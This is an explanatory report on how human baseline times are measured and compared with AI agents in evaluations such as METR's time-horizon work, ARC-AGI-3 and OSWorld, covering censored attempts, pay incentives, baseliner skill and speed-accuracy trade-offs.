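METR calculates human completion times only from successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring how the chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts per task. They also wanted to exclude failures from causes that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom.

METR acknowledges that averaging only successful attempts makes the human times too short, especially on long tasks. Slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience, and their attempts are then left out of the average. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two imaginary tasks, one that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and one that takes anywhere from 1 to 100. Most of METR's attempts ended within eight hours. With a strict eight-hour cutoff, the successes on both tasks would be spread evenly between one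 and eight hours. Both tasks would then get a human time of about four hours, even though about 78% of people would finish the shorter task and 7% the longer one.

An unfinished run still contains information. Someone who gives up after two hours has shown that they needed more than two hours. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because many patients are still alive when a trial ends, and they call such observations censored. The Kaplan-Meier estimator is a standard way of using them. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm (2026)* gives its formula:

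S(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every moment up to *t* at which the event occurs

The event here is finishing the task (for patients, it is usually death), so S(*t*) is the estimated share of people who need longer than *t*. Each time somebody finishes, *d* is the number who finish at that moment and *n* is the number still working just before.

Take the same three people, who finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and add two who give up after 120 and 240.

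| Minutes | What happens | Still working just before | Estimated share who need longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | One person finishes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 60 | One person finishes | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 90 | One person finishes | 3 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 120 | One person gives up | 2 | 40% |
| 240 | One person gives up | 1 | 40% |

The median is 90 minutes, the time at which the share of people still unfinished first falls to half or below. The geometric mean of the successes was 60 minutes. The gap comes entirely from counting the two people who didn't finish, since the median of the three successes is also 60 minutes. If those two had finished at the moment they gave up, the geometric mean of all five times would be 91 minutes, and the real figure must be higher if they would eventually have finished.

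A person who gives up reduces the number still working but doesn't count as having finished. If the second of the two had left after 50 minutes instead of 240, three people would still be working just before the 60-minute mark. The share would fall to 80% × 2/3 = 53% at 60 minutes and to 27% at 90 minutes. The median would still be 90 minutes.

The method cannot always produce a median completion time, particularly for METR's longest tasks. When most people fail after working longer than the slowest person who succeeds, the estimated share who have not yet succeeded never falls to half. The evaluator can then say only that the median time is longer than the slowest successful time.

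### When giving up breaks the method

Kaplan-Meier assumes that people who drop out would have finished at the same rate as those who stay. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs (2026)* states the assumption formally. Given the information in the model, when a person drops out must be independent of when the event (here, finishing the task) would have happened. The assumption usually fails because some hidden factor influences both.

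A time limit that applies to everyone doesn't cause this problem, because it stops everyone at eight hours whether they were five minutes or five days from finishing. But METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a task and move to one where they expected to earn more. Someone who quits after realizing that a task will take all day has dropped out because their completion time would have been long. How hard a person finds the task is a hidden factor that affects both whether they quit and how long they would take to finish.

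In the example, suppose the two who gave up had realized early that they would struggle and left after 30 and 35 minutes. Three people would then be working just before the 40-minute mark. The estimated share needing longer would fall to 67% at 40 minutes, 33% at 60 and zero at 90, for a median of 60 minutes. Ignoring the two people would give the same median. They would be no faster than before, but because they left before anyone finished, the estimate would not reflect how slow they were.

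Pay can also bias the result the other way if the people who leave are the capable ones, who can find better-paid tasks. Evaluators can't tell which has happened from the times alone. It would help if they asked people why they stopped and how much longer they thought they would need, or paid them by the hour up to a fixed limit.

Counting failed attempts seems to change METR's published results substantially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in late November and found that the human times lengthened enough to raise agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons rise because the tasks the agents complete are now rated as taking humans longer. The horizons' doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

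Another error probably works in the opposite direction. METR noted in its March analysis that when measurements are noisy, many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to have been overestimated by chance. Noise may therefore make the ratings of the longest tasks too high, while slow people quitting may make them too low, and nobody has established which error is larger.

### What the clock includes

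Completion time runs from receiving the task to submitting the result, so it includes the time METR's baseliners spent reading instructions and working out how to submit.

The time people spend reading instructions is roughly fixed, so it barely matters in an eight-hour task but distorts comparisons between short ones. If reading takes five minutes, a task with five minutes of real work is rated at 10 minutes and one with 55 minutes is rated at 60. The second task looks six times as long but involves eleven times as much work. Subtracting an average reading time would help a little, though people differ in how carefully they read. It is safer to log when each person stops reading and starts working, or to start the timer after the general instructions, as METR did for its tasks of a few seconds. Evaluators who exclude reading time for people should remember that the agent has to read the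 instructions too.

### Times that nobody measured

When a task has no times from successful attempts to average, METR estimates a completion time. Its researchers consider how long similar tasks took and how long people needed in informal quality checks, and sometimes they consult an expert.

Using estimated rather than measured human completion times has become more common as the tasks have grown longer. About 12% of METR's original tasks had estimated times. After METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, the share was 29%, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this lack of measured times was one reason why results for the newest models were much noisier than in 2025.

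METR published an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

METR does not have human baselines for every task, mostly because of cost. In a reply to the HCAST contributor's critique, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselines and would have liked to have them for all tasks.

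METR's March analysis found that about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. But METR could check only the estimates for tasks that somebody had also completed under timed conditions. Many of the tasks that rely on an estimate are ones nobody completed, and researchers may estimate their length less accurately.

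The contributor's own task shows how an estimate can go wrong. No baseliner completed it, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor says the tester was honest but does not defend the arrangement. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at only 10. When the contributor repeated METR's original analysis without any tasks whose times were estimated, the overall trend hardly changed. One likely explanation is that agents at the time failed nearly all of those tasks. If so, errors in the estimates will affect the trend more as agents improve.

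Some evaluators don't time people. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which covers models up to February 2026, uses a language model to estimate how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help.

The clearest comparison of estimated and measured completion times uses SWE-bench Verified. Its annotators sorted software fixes into four time ranges by estimating how long an engineer would take after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues converted each range to a single time by taking the geometric mean of its endpoints. They used one minute as the lower end of the shortest range, so "under 15 minutes" became 3.9 minutes. They then had contractors attempt six of the fixes.

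| Annotators' range | Time used for the estimate | Contractors' time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (four fixes) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | not tested |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (two fixes) |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | not tested |

The four fixes predicted to take under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the two longer fixes took about as long as predicted. Six fixes is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense because the annotators had in mind someone who already knew the code, and the contractors had to learn it first. Learning the code can take up most of a short job but only a small part of a long one.

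Weaker agents succeed mainly on the easy fixes, so the low estimates made those agents look worse than they were. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 0.83 minutes using these estimates, compared with 6.42 minutes on METR's tasks. The stronger o1 had a time horizon of 51 minutes using these estimates and 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

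## How much depends on who the people are and how hard they try?

The contractors who took so long on the SWE-bench fixes were skilled professionals, and they were slow only compared with people who already knew the code. Whether a result counts as "human level" therefore depends on which people it is compared with, and evaluators have chosen very different groups.

### Whose performance counts as human?

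For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public without selecting them for training or ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, calls for a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biological work relevant to biosecurity, required its baseliners to have a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming.

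METR's baseliners are professionals too. Kwa and colleagues report that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities and that they average about five years of relevant experience, with software engineers having more than the others. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained why METR hires such people in episode *47* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He said that times from people picked at random off the street would be useless because they don't do this work in real life. His example of a medium-sized task is writing a short script to process a small data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior 15 to 30 minutes.

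Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times shorter. But in its January 2026 note, METR says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. An agent that only matches METR's baseliners may therefore be well ahead of the average engineer but still behind top engineers at AI companies.

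Skill can make a large difference even on a single task. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives solving times for several security exercises by level of experience. On one of them, beginners averaged 3.0 hours, intermediate players 1.69 and experts 0.62. An agent that took two hours would be faster than the average beginner but take about three times as long as the average expert. The average for everyone was 1.78 hours, but it depends on how many beginners and experts took part. Times also varied widely within a group, with a standard deviation of almost two hours among intermediate players.

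Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised an objection to timing only qualified people. Most people take a couple of minutes to multiply 67 by 34 by hand, and someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may take about as long. Measured by completion time, the two tasks are equally hard, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already answer science questions that few people can, yet they often failed at mundane jobs with many steps. He hoped that how long a competent person takes would come closer to measuring the ability to complete a job.

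Which people to test depends on the decision the result is meant to inform. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both consider it high risk for a system to be able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, so junior researchers are the natural baseline for that threshold. Both companies also worry about a system that helps a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. An expert baseline can show that a model has knowledge a novice lacks, but measuring how much the model helps would require testing novices with and without it.

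### The experiment on METR's own code

Skill is only part of the difference between people. To test agents on real work, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's internal code repositories. They split one issue that contained two unrelated requests, which made six tasks. The repository's maintainers had already done these tasks as part of their jobs, and METR recorded how long they took. Outside contractors then attempted four of the tasks, and agents running on three models from 2024 attempted all six.

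Maintainers graded the results by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it into the code as it stood, 0.75 if it had only minor blemishes, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. These were the four tasks that contractors attempted:

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | GPT-4o, average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average score | o1, average score |
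|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stopped with a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Add a missing reweighting step to a statistical analysis | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half of the issue that METR split | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

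The low end of the 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers comes from the reweighting task. The contractor's work on that task wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes, so the true gap there was more than 5-fold.

The explanation is that maintainers have context the contractors lacked. When a maintainer sees a bug, they may remember a similar one, know which file to open, and know whether their organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The written request includes none of this, so the contractors had to work it out, and some also had to learn the tools. Kwa and colleagues mention contractors asking what DVC was (a program for managing data and analysis steps) or trying to remember what bootstrapping meant. A job that takes five minutes to type could easily require an hour of reading first.

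The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. GPT-4o had a time horizon of about nine minutes on METR's other tasks, so it should have completed more than half of any set of five-minute tasks. But it averaged only 0.12 on the three jobs that took a maintainer five minutes. A score that low would be expected if the jobs were 69- to 93-minute tasks, as they were for the contractors. The result for o1 is less clear. It had a time horizon of 39 minutes and averaged 0.58 on the same jobs, which is lower than the maintainers' times would predict but higher than the contractors' times would.

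The agents also struggled for different reasons than the contractors did. The agents knew what DVC and bootstrapping were, but they had trouble with the larger context of the codebase. No agent completed the comment-writing task in about 30 runs, although it was the simplest task for the maintainers. The contractors' times may therefore have predicted the agents' results even though the two groups found different things difficult.

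On its page of current results, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. If the ratios above held generally, an agent with a one-hour time horizon would succeed about half the time on jobs that take a maintainer roughly 3 to 12 minutes. They may not hold, because they come from four tasks in one repository and the agents are two years out of date. A newer agent might pick up an unfamiliar codebase much faster than a contractor can, and then neither group's times would predict its success very well.

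Context also matters for grading. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution, compared with 8 minutes for contractors. They also agreed with each other far more, with a correlation between graders of about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. Evaluators who hire outside graders to save money may add a lot of noise to both the human and the agent scores.

### Why a contractor may gain by giving up

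METR's bonuses for success and for speed can make quitting the best choice, though they seem like sensible ways to get people to try hard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success earns a $200 bonus. A contractor has spent an hour on a hard task and thinks four more hours would give them a 25% chance of finishing. Continuing is worth $50 on average, or $12.50 an hour. If they could instead start a new task with an 80% chance of finishing in two hours, they should switch, because the new task is worth $160 on average, or $80 an hour. They might as well submit a guess before switching, since even a 10% chance of being right is worth $20 for a minute's work. The speed bonus makes switching even more attractive, because someone who has already lost an hour is unlikely to beat anyone's time.

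This distorts both the human success rate and the completion time. The contractor's early exit counts as a failure, which lowers the success rate, even though they might have finished with more patience. It also makes METR's average completion time too short, because the average excludes the slow attempt. A lucky guess shortens the average further by counting as a quick success.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes the baselines on these grounds. The contributor also worries that the trend in agents' progress would look steeper than it is as agents move from tasks with measured times to tasks with estimated times. The measured tasks tend to be easier, and people quitting makes them look easier still, while the estimated tasks tend to be harder and the estimates may exaggerate their length.

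Kwa and colleagues largely accept the point about quitting, and explain that METR designed the pay to get as many successful attempts as possible. But they draw a different conclusion about the trend, arguing that if the longest tasks take people longer than recorded, METR has underestimated what agents can do and possibly how fast they are improving. The two arguments are compatible, since one is about the measured times and the other is mostly about the estimates.

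The human time horizon shows how large the effect might be. When Kwa and colleagues calculated it for the baseliners the same way as for the agents, they got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, had already overtaken METR's professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human success rates anyway and projects that agents will match people at every task length in roughly 2026 or 2027. That date would presumably be later if people had been paid to persist.

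The same behavior appeared in the puzzle games of *ARC-AGI-3*, where participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. A few raced through the games, abandoning the hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The Foundation excluded their sessions and attributed the behavior to a misunderstanding of the incentive. But these participants may have understood it, since they lost no money by giving up and could earn $5 on the next game. Quick exits also went beyond these few people. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1, although staff didn't prompt anyone to stop before 20 minutes.

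Researchers have not agreed on how to pay people in such studies. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI and found that 47 described both base pay and a bonus, while 41 mentioned only base pay. *ABC-Bench* paid its biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. If the payment didn't depend on the score, a biologist could earn the most per hour by submitting passable answers quickly. Hourly pay would remove the reason to rush or quit, but the recorded times would probably be longer.

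### Quick or careful

Even with no money at stake, people have to decide when their work is good enough to submit, and the instructions influence that decision. An engineer might have a working script after 40 minutes and believe it has a 70% chance of passing the scorer's tests, which another 20 minutes of checking would raise to 85%. The engineer would submit at 40 minutes if told to finish as quickly as possible, but would keep checking if told that mistakes have serious consequences. The evaluator would record either 70% accuracy in 40 minutes or 85% in an hour for the same person. An agent with an 80% success rate would be more accurate than the engineer in the first case but less accurate in the second.

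METR asked the same pool of people to work quickly on HCAST and to get the best score they could on RE-Bench. The tasks also differed, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the instructions mattered.

METR's agents face less pressure than its baseliners. According to METR, the agents work under limits on time and text, and staff check afterwards whether the text limit gave a model enough room. The agents therefore had room to check their work, while the people competed for speed bonuses. This probably makes the agents look more accurate relative to people, but it also makes the agents look slower than they could be.

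People respond to what they think the evaluator is measuring. In *ARC-AGI-3*, where efficiency means using few moves, some players who had found a solution restarted the level to complete it in fewer moves. This improved their efficiency but usually made them spend longer on the game. If the Foundation had scored them on speed, they would have had a reason to continue instead of restarting.

### Is a person with an AI assistant still the baseline?

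METR banned AI tools for its HCAST participants, and *ABC-Bench* banned them for its biologists. A ban lets researchers compare an agent with a person working without AI. It also keeps the human reference stable, because an unaided engineer in 2026 is probably much like one in 2024. To enforce its ban, *ABC-Bench* used screenshots from Upwork, the freelancing site, and compared the biologists' submissions with answers written by AI models.

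RE-Bench allowed AI tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), published in November, let the two people who attempted each task use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. These baselines show whether an agent on its own can match a person who works the way many people now do, which is the more relevant comparison for an employer deciding whether the person is still needed. But they go out of date as the tools improve. People who attempted RE-Bench in 2024 had only that year's assistants, and the pass mark for agents still reflects that level of help.

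A third option is to give both sides the same assistant for one part of the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well people and models design experiments, so an AI coder ran the experiments for both, and people could not use AI to design them or interpret the results. This removes differences in coding ability from the comparison, but it also means the result is weak evidence of who would do better at the whole job.

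Some human scores now include help from AI. In *SciΠvot* (2026), 13 PhD students and postdocs read records of research projects and chose which of two plans matched a senior researcher's correction. An AI assistant was available to explain the record and the differences between the plans, but the person made the final choice. They were right in 182 of 248 cases, or 73.4%. There was no unaided group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the assistant contributed. A model that scored 75% alone would roughly match people who had AI help, but the gap between it and unaided people could be larger or smaller.

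Finding people who will work without AI is also getting harder. METR (2026) saw this in a study that randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour in the original study to $50, which probably put some people off. METR thinks the main cause, though, was that developers had come to expect more of AI.

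That study measured how much AI helps developers, but anyone collecting an unaided baseline has to recruit from the same population. The people who agree to work without AI may be those who benefit least from it, and the tasks they agree to do may be those on which it helps least. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Higher pay would probably bring back some of the people who decline.

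### The average person, the best person or a team

With only a few people per task, the human baseline depends heavily on how their results are summarized. *ABC-Bench* uses the mean expert score, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn take the best attempt from at least two experts on each task. Samples are smallest where the work is hardest because long tasks need more specialized people, who cost more and fail more often, according to AXRP's interview with Rein.

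Taking the best result makes the human score depend on how many people the evaluator hired. If each person independently has a probability *p* of completing a task, the probability that at least one of *n* people completes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% for two people, 94% for four and 99.9% for ten. Using the best of ten people therefore nearly doubles the human baseline without any individual improving. Comparing the best of several people with an agent's average run favors the people, just as comparing one person with the best of an agent's ten runs would favor the agent.

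The Foundation says people can solve 100% of the games in *ARC-AGI-3*, but this figure reflects the best players: at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which the Foundation designed to be easier than the private ones. Participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. An agent that completed 60% of the public games would be below the 100% that people achieved collectively but well above the average participant.

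In 2026, the Foundation stopped comparing an agent's number of moves on each level with the second-best person's and began using the median person's. On at least one level, the second-best score partly reflected luck, because players had to guess at an early choice that determined whether they could still match the minimum number of moves. ARC Prize reports that the switch to the median and a change to the maximum score per level together raised scores by about half a percentage point. The effect was probably small because agents were so far behind both the second-best and the median person. The best model had scored 0.5% on the official leaderboard at the launch in March.

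This median covers only the people who completed the level. If their number is even, the Foundation uses the higher of the two middle move counts. On hard levels, the reference is therefore still a strong player. When only two of 12 people finish, for example, it is the second-best of all 12, as it was under the old rule.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much such choices affect their results by rating tasks first by the fastest successful person and then by the slowest. They report that their findings were largely robust to changes of this kind. This is reassuring about the trend over time, where the same choice applies to every agent. A claim that a particular agent is faster than people is much more sensitive to the choice, because using the fastest person instead of the slowest could reverse it.

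Some comparisons use teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), by the developers of an agent called CAI, describes the agent's performance in a 48-hour competition on the security of industrial control systems. CAI scored its first 10,000 points at 1,846 an hour. This was 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams and 76% faster than the average of the top ten, so including five weaker teams roughly doubled its lead. But a human team finished the competition ahead of CAI, with 19,900 points to 18,900. A team's clock time also understates the human labor, since several people can work on different problems at once. If a team of four takes six hours, that may be 24 hours of work. An agent that takes eight hours would be slower than the team but use a third of the working time.

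## How can speed and accuracy be compared together?

A worker can gain accuracy by spending more time, or save time by accepting more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. For example, a script might have a 70% chance of passing if an engineer submits it after 40 minutes, and an 85% chance after an hour. Whoever sets up an agent makes a similar choice when deciding how much the model should reason before it acts. If a person scores higher and the agent finishes sooner, the difference may reflect ability, or only how each traded accuracy for time.

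### Two points on two curves

Psychologists have studied this trade-off for more than a century. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes a 1911 experiment in which people judged which of two lines was longer. When the experimenter sorted the answers by response time, accuracy varied with time in an orderly way. The usual explanation is that people gather noisy evidence until they have enough to commit to an answer. People who require more evidence answer more slowly but are right more often, because the noise has more time to average out.

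Rewards and penalties can change how much evidence people demand before answering. The psychologist Paul Fitts awarded one point for a fast, correct answer. To encourage speed, he deducted 0.5 points for slow, correct answers and 0.1 for fast, wrong ones. To encourage accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. The swap changed both speed and accuracy, even without spoken instructions.

Researchers often describe the trade-off with a curve that starts at a minimum time, rises steeply and then levels off. For a task on which guessing almost never works, the curve can take this form:

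accuracy = *A* × (1 − e^(−(*t* − *t*₀)/*k*)), for any time *t* longer than *t*₀

Here *A* is the highest accuracy the worker can reach, *t*₀ is the time needed before any success is possible, and *k* sets how slowly accuracy rises after that. In an invented example, a person has a ceiling of 95%, a minimum time of 10 minutes and a *k* of 17 minutes, while an agent has a ceiling of 65%, a minimum time of one minute and a *k* of two minutes.

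| Time allowed | Person's accuracy | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0% | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 42% | 65% |
| 30 minutes | 66% | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 65% |

If a person and an agent each worked at their own pace, an evaluator might record 90% accuracy in 60 minutes for the person and 60% in 6 minutes for the agent. Those two results don't show that the agent would score higher under any time limit shorter than about half an hour, or that a full hour would raise its accuracy by only five points. Heitz calls such averages a "snapshot" because they don't separate the worker's strategy from the difficulty of the task.

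An experiment by Heitz and a colleague shows that testing at a single deadline can hide a difference between groups. People with high and low working memory capacity identified a letter surrounded by distracting letters, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder trials, both groups were at chance when very rushed and appeared equally accurate when they had enough time. In between, the high-capacity group gained accuracy faster. With only one deadline, the researchers could have found a clear gap or none, depending on which deadline they picked.

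An evaluator could measure the human curve for agent tasks by randomly assigning baseliners to different time limits. Heitz says three limits are enough to fit a curve, but each needs its own baseliners, so three would require roughly three times as many people as one. The laboratory curves also come from decisions that take about a second or less, whereas accuracy on a long programming task may rise in jumps, for example when a failed test reveals the bug.

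### Why a single combined score misleads

Psychologists have tried to combine the two measures into one number. The oldest attempt is the inverse efficiency score, for which lower is better:

inverse efficiency score = mean time of correct responses / success rate

*On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* (Vandierendonck, 2021) gives the example of someone who averages 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time, for a score of 900/0.9 = 1,000 milliseconds. In the earlier example, if successes take the average time, the person scores 60/0.9 = 66.7 minutes and the agent scores 6/0.6 = 10 minutes. By this measure, the agent is nearly seven times as efficient.

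This score makes sense if a worker could retry every failed task with the same chance of success each time, and if failures took as long as successes. At a success rate of *p*, the worker would need 1/*p* attempts on average, so the score would equal the average time needed per success.

Agents' repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of how fast agents operate a computer, ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 desktop tasks. The agent fully completed 87.2% of the tasks in an average run. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the agent would almost certainly have solved every task at least once in five runs. It solved only 88.0% of them, because it failed the same six tasks every time.

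The score also lets speed make up for almost any number of errors. An agent that answers in three seconds and is right 1% of the time scores five minutes, which beats both the person and the 60% agent. People and agents can easily differ tenfold in time, while their success rates often differ by less than a factor of two, so the faster one usually gets the better score. In the psychology experiments reported in *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, the score likewise correlated much more strongly with response time than with accuracy.

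As Vandierendonck explains, the score cancels out the trade-off only if time and accuracy change by the same factor. If someone who is right 60% of the time worked twice as long, they would have to be right 120% of the time, which is impossible. Townsend and Ashby, who introduced the score, warned researchers not to use it when they suspect a trade-off.

A newer alternative, the balanced integration score, measures how many standard deviations each worker's accuracy and time are above or below the sample average, then subtracts the time figure from the accuracy figure. This gives accuracy and time equal weight, but each worker's score then depends on who else is in the sample. With only one person and one agent, the two tie whenever one is faster and the other is more accurate, however large the differences are.

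### The Pareto frontier

Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by plotting both measures and finding the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. The person with 90% in 60 minutes and the agent with 60% in 6 minutes are both on it. A second agent with 55% in 9 minutes would not be, because the first agent is faster and more accurate. If a third agent scored 92% in 20 minutes, the person would no longer be on the frontier.

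Aggarwal and colleagues drew such frontiers for 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on tasks from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. Their scores include partial credit. At the accurate end of the frontier, the fastest combination was Claude Opus 5 at low effort, which scored 87.6% in an average of 86 seconds. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% in 90 seconds at low effort and 91.6% in 127 seconds at its highest effort. Kimi K3, a model with openly available weights, scored 89.6% but took 444 seconds, so it was well off the frontier.

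The frontier doesn't reflect the size of a difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the top score of 91.6% but took 0.3 seconds longer than Astra, so it missed the frontier. Yet Astra's average time at low effort varied by about two seconds between runs of the whole test. Gemini also cost $0.11 a task, compared with $0.71 for Astra, so it would be on the frontier if cost were a third measure.

A frontier rules out bad options but doesn't show which of the rest is best. At the highest effort, Astra takes 37 seconds longer than at low effort and scores 0.8 percentage points higher, which is less than half a task out of 50. Whether that gain is worth the wait depends on how serious an error would be, which a chart of times and scores doesn't show.

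### What the agent's clock measures

An evaluator needs to time a person and an agent by the same rules to put them on the same chart. In cua-speedrun, the clock starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit. The timed period excludes creating the virtual computer, setting up the task, starting the agent and scoring the result.

Aggarwal and colleagues divide total time into environment time and agent time. Environment time covers carrying out the agent's actions and returning screenshots, including any pauses the agent requests. Agent time covers the rest, which is model calls and the harness's own processing. At low effort, Astra averaged 89.5 seconds, with 75.7 seconds of agent time and 13.8 seconds of environment time. If Astra's behavior had stayed the same, a faster environment could have reduced this average by at most about 15%.

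These averages include failed tasks, but METR's human times include only successes. An agent that gives up quickly will look faster, and one that gets stuck until it reaches the limit will look slower. A fair comparison would treat failures the same way for agents and humans, or report successes and failures separately. The times also depend on the speed of the model provider's servers during the test, so the same agent could be faster or slower a month later.

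Part of an agent's time is a delay that evaluators built in. In standard setups, two to three seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot. A click in OSWorld's own software takes about 2.5 seconds, of which 2.0 are a fixed wait that happens to give the program time to respond. Over 50 steps, the whole delay adds about two minutes. A person has no fixed wait and can click on a menu as soon as they see it open.

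Removing the delay does not always reduce total time. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster system that returned a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds, and tested Astra with it at low effort. Excluding pauses that the agent requested, environment time fell from 12.7 seconds a task to 0.3, but total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. The score was almost the same.

The screenshots were now arriving before the programs had reacted. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. It also asked for more pauses and took more steps. The researchers attribute this to the models' training, which had not taught them to use a computer that responds at this speed. People can also struggle at first with an unfamiliar interface, but they usually notice when a window is about to open.

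### Less reasoning can take longer

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate to work through a problem before acting. One would expect higher effort to make an agent slower and more accurate. It often does, but these results from Aggarwal and colleagues include some exceptions:

| Model and benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
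| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | 33.6% in 492 seconds | 57.6% in 268 seconds | 59.6% in 337 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | 91.6% in 127 seconds | 91.6% in 250 seconds | 87.6% in 348 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld 2.0 (longer tasks) | 35.3% in 1,387 seconds | 59.9% in 2,052 seconds | 60.2% in 3,059 seconds |

At low effort, the Gemini 3 Flash Preview agent generated less than half as much text per task as at medium effort, but it called the model 56 times instead of 33. It repeated actions that weren't working, such as trying to fill in spreadsheet cells with key combinations instead of typing the text. At medium effort, the agent thought a little longer before each step but took so many fewer steps that it finished in just over half the time.

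For the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort took longer on OSWorld for no worthwhile gain in score, but it improved the score by almost 25 points on the harder benchmark. An evaluator who tests only one setting may therefore pick one that is slower or less accurate than necessary, or both. The harness also affects speed and accuracy. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% in 74 seconds with a simple harness and 75.6% in 145 seconds with Codex. At medium effort, the simple harness was both faster and more accurate than Codex.

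A fair comparison should therefore test the agent at several settings and, preferably, people under several time limits. If the evaluator picks the agent's best setting after seeing the results, the agent has an advantage over people who had only one try. Choosing the setting on separate practice tasks avoids this.

### Why step counts mislead

Counting steps is an alternative to measuring time, which depends on servers and built-in delays. Step counts work in *ARC-AGI-3*, where people and agents choose from the same short list of moves, but nobody has settled what counts as one step on an ordinary computer.

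Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 people and compared them with agents on 16 work tasks, such as analyzing data and designing a logo. The average human recording contained 5,831 actions. They merged consecutive key presses and consecutive scrolls, and combined pairs of clicks within a tenth of a second into double clicks. That left an average of 981 actions, compared with about 34 for the agents.

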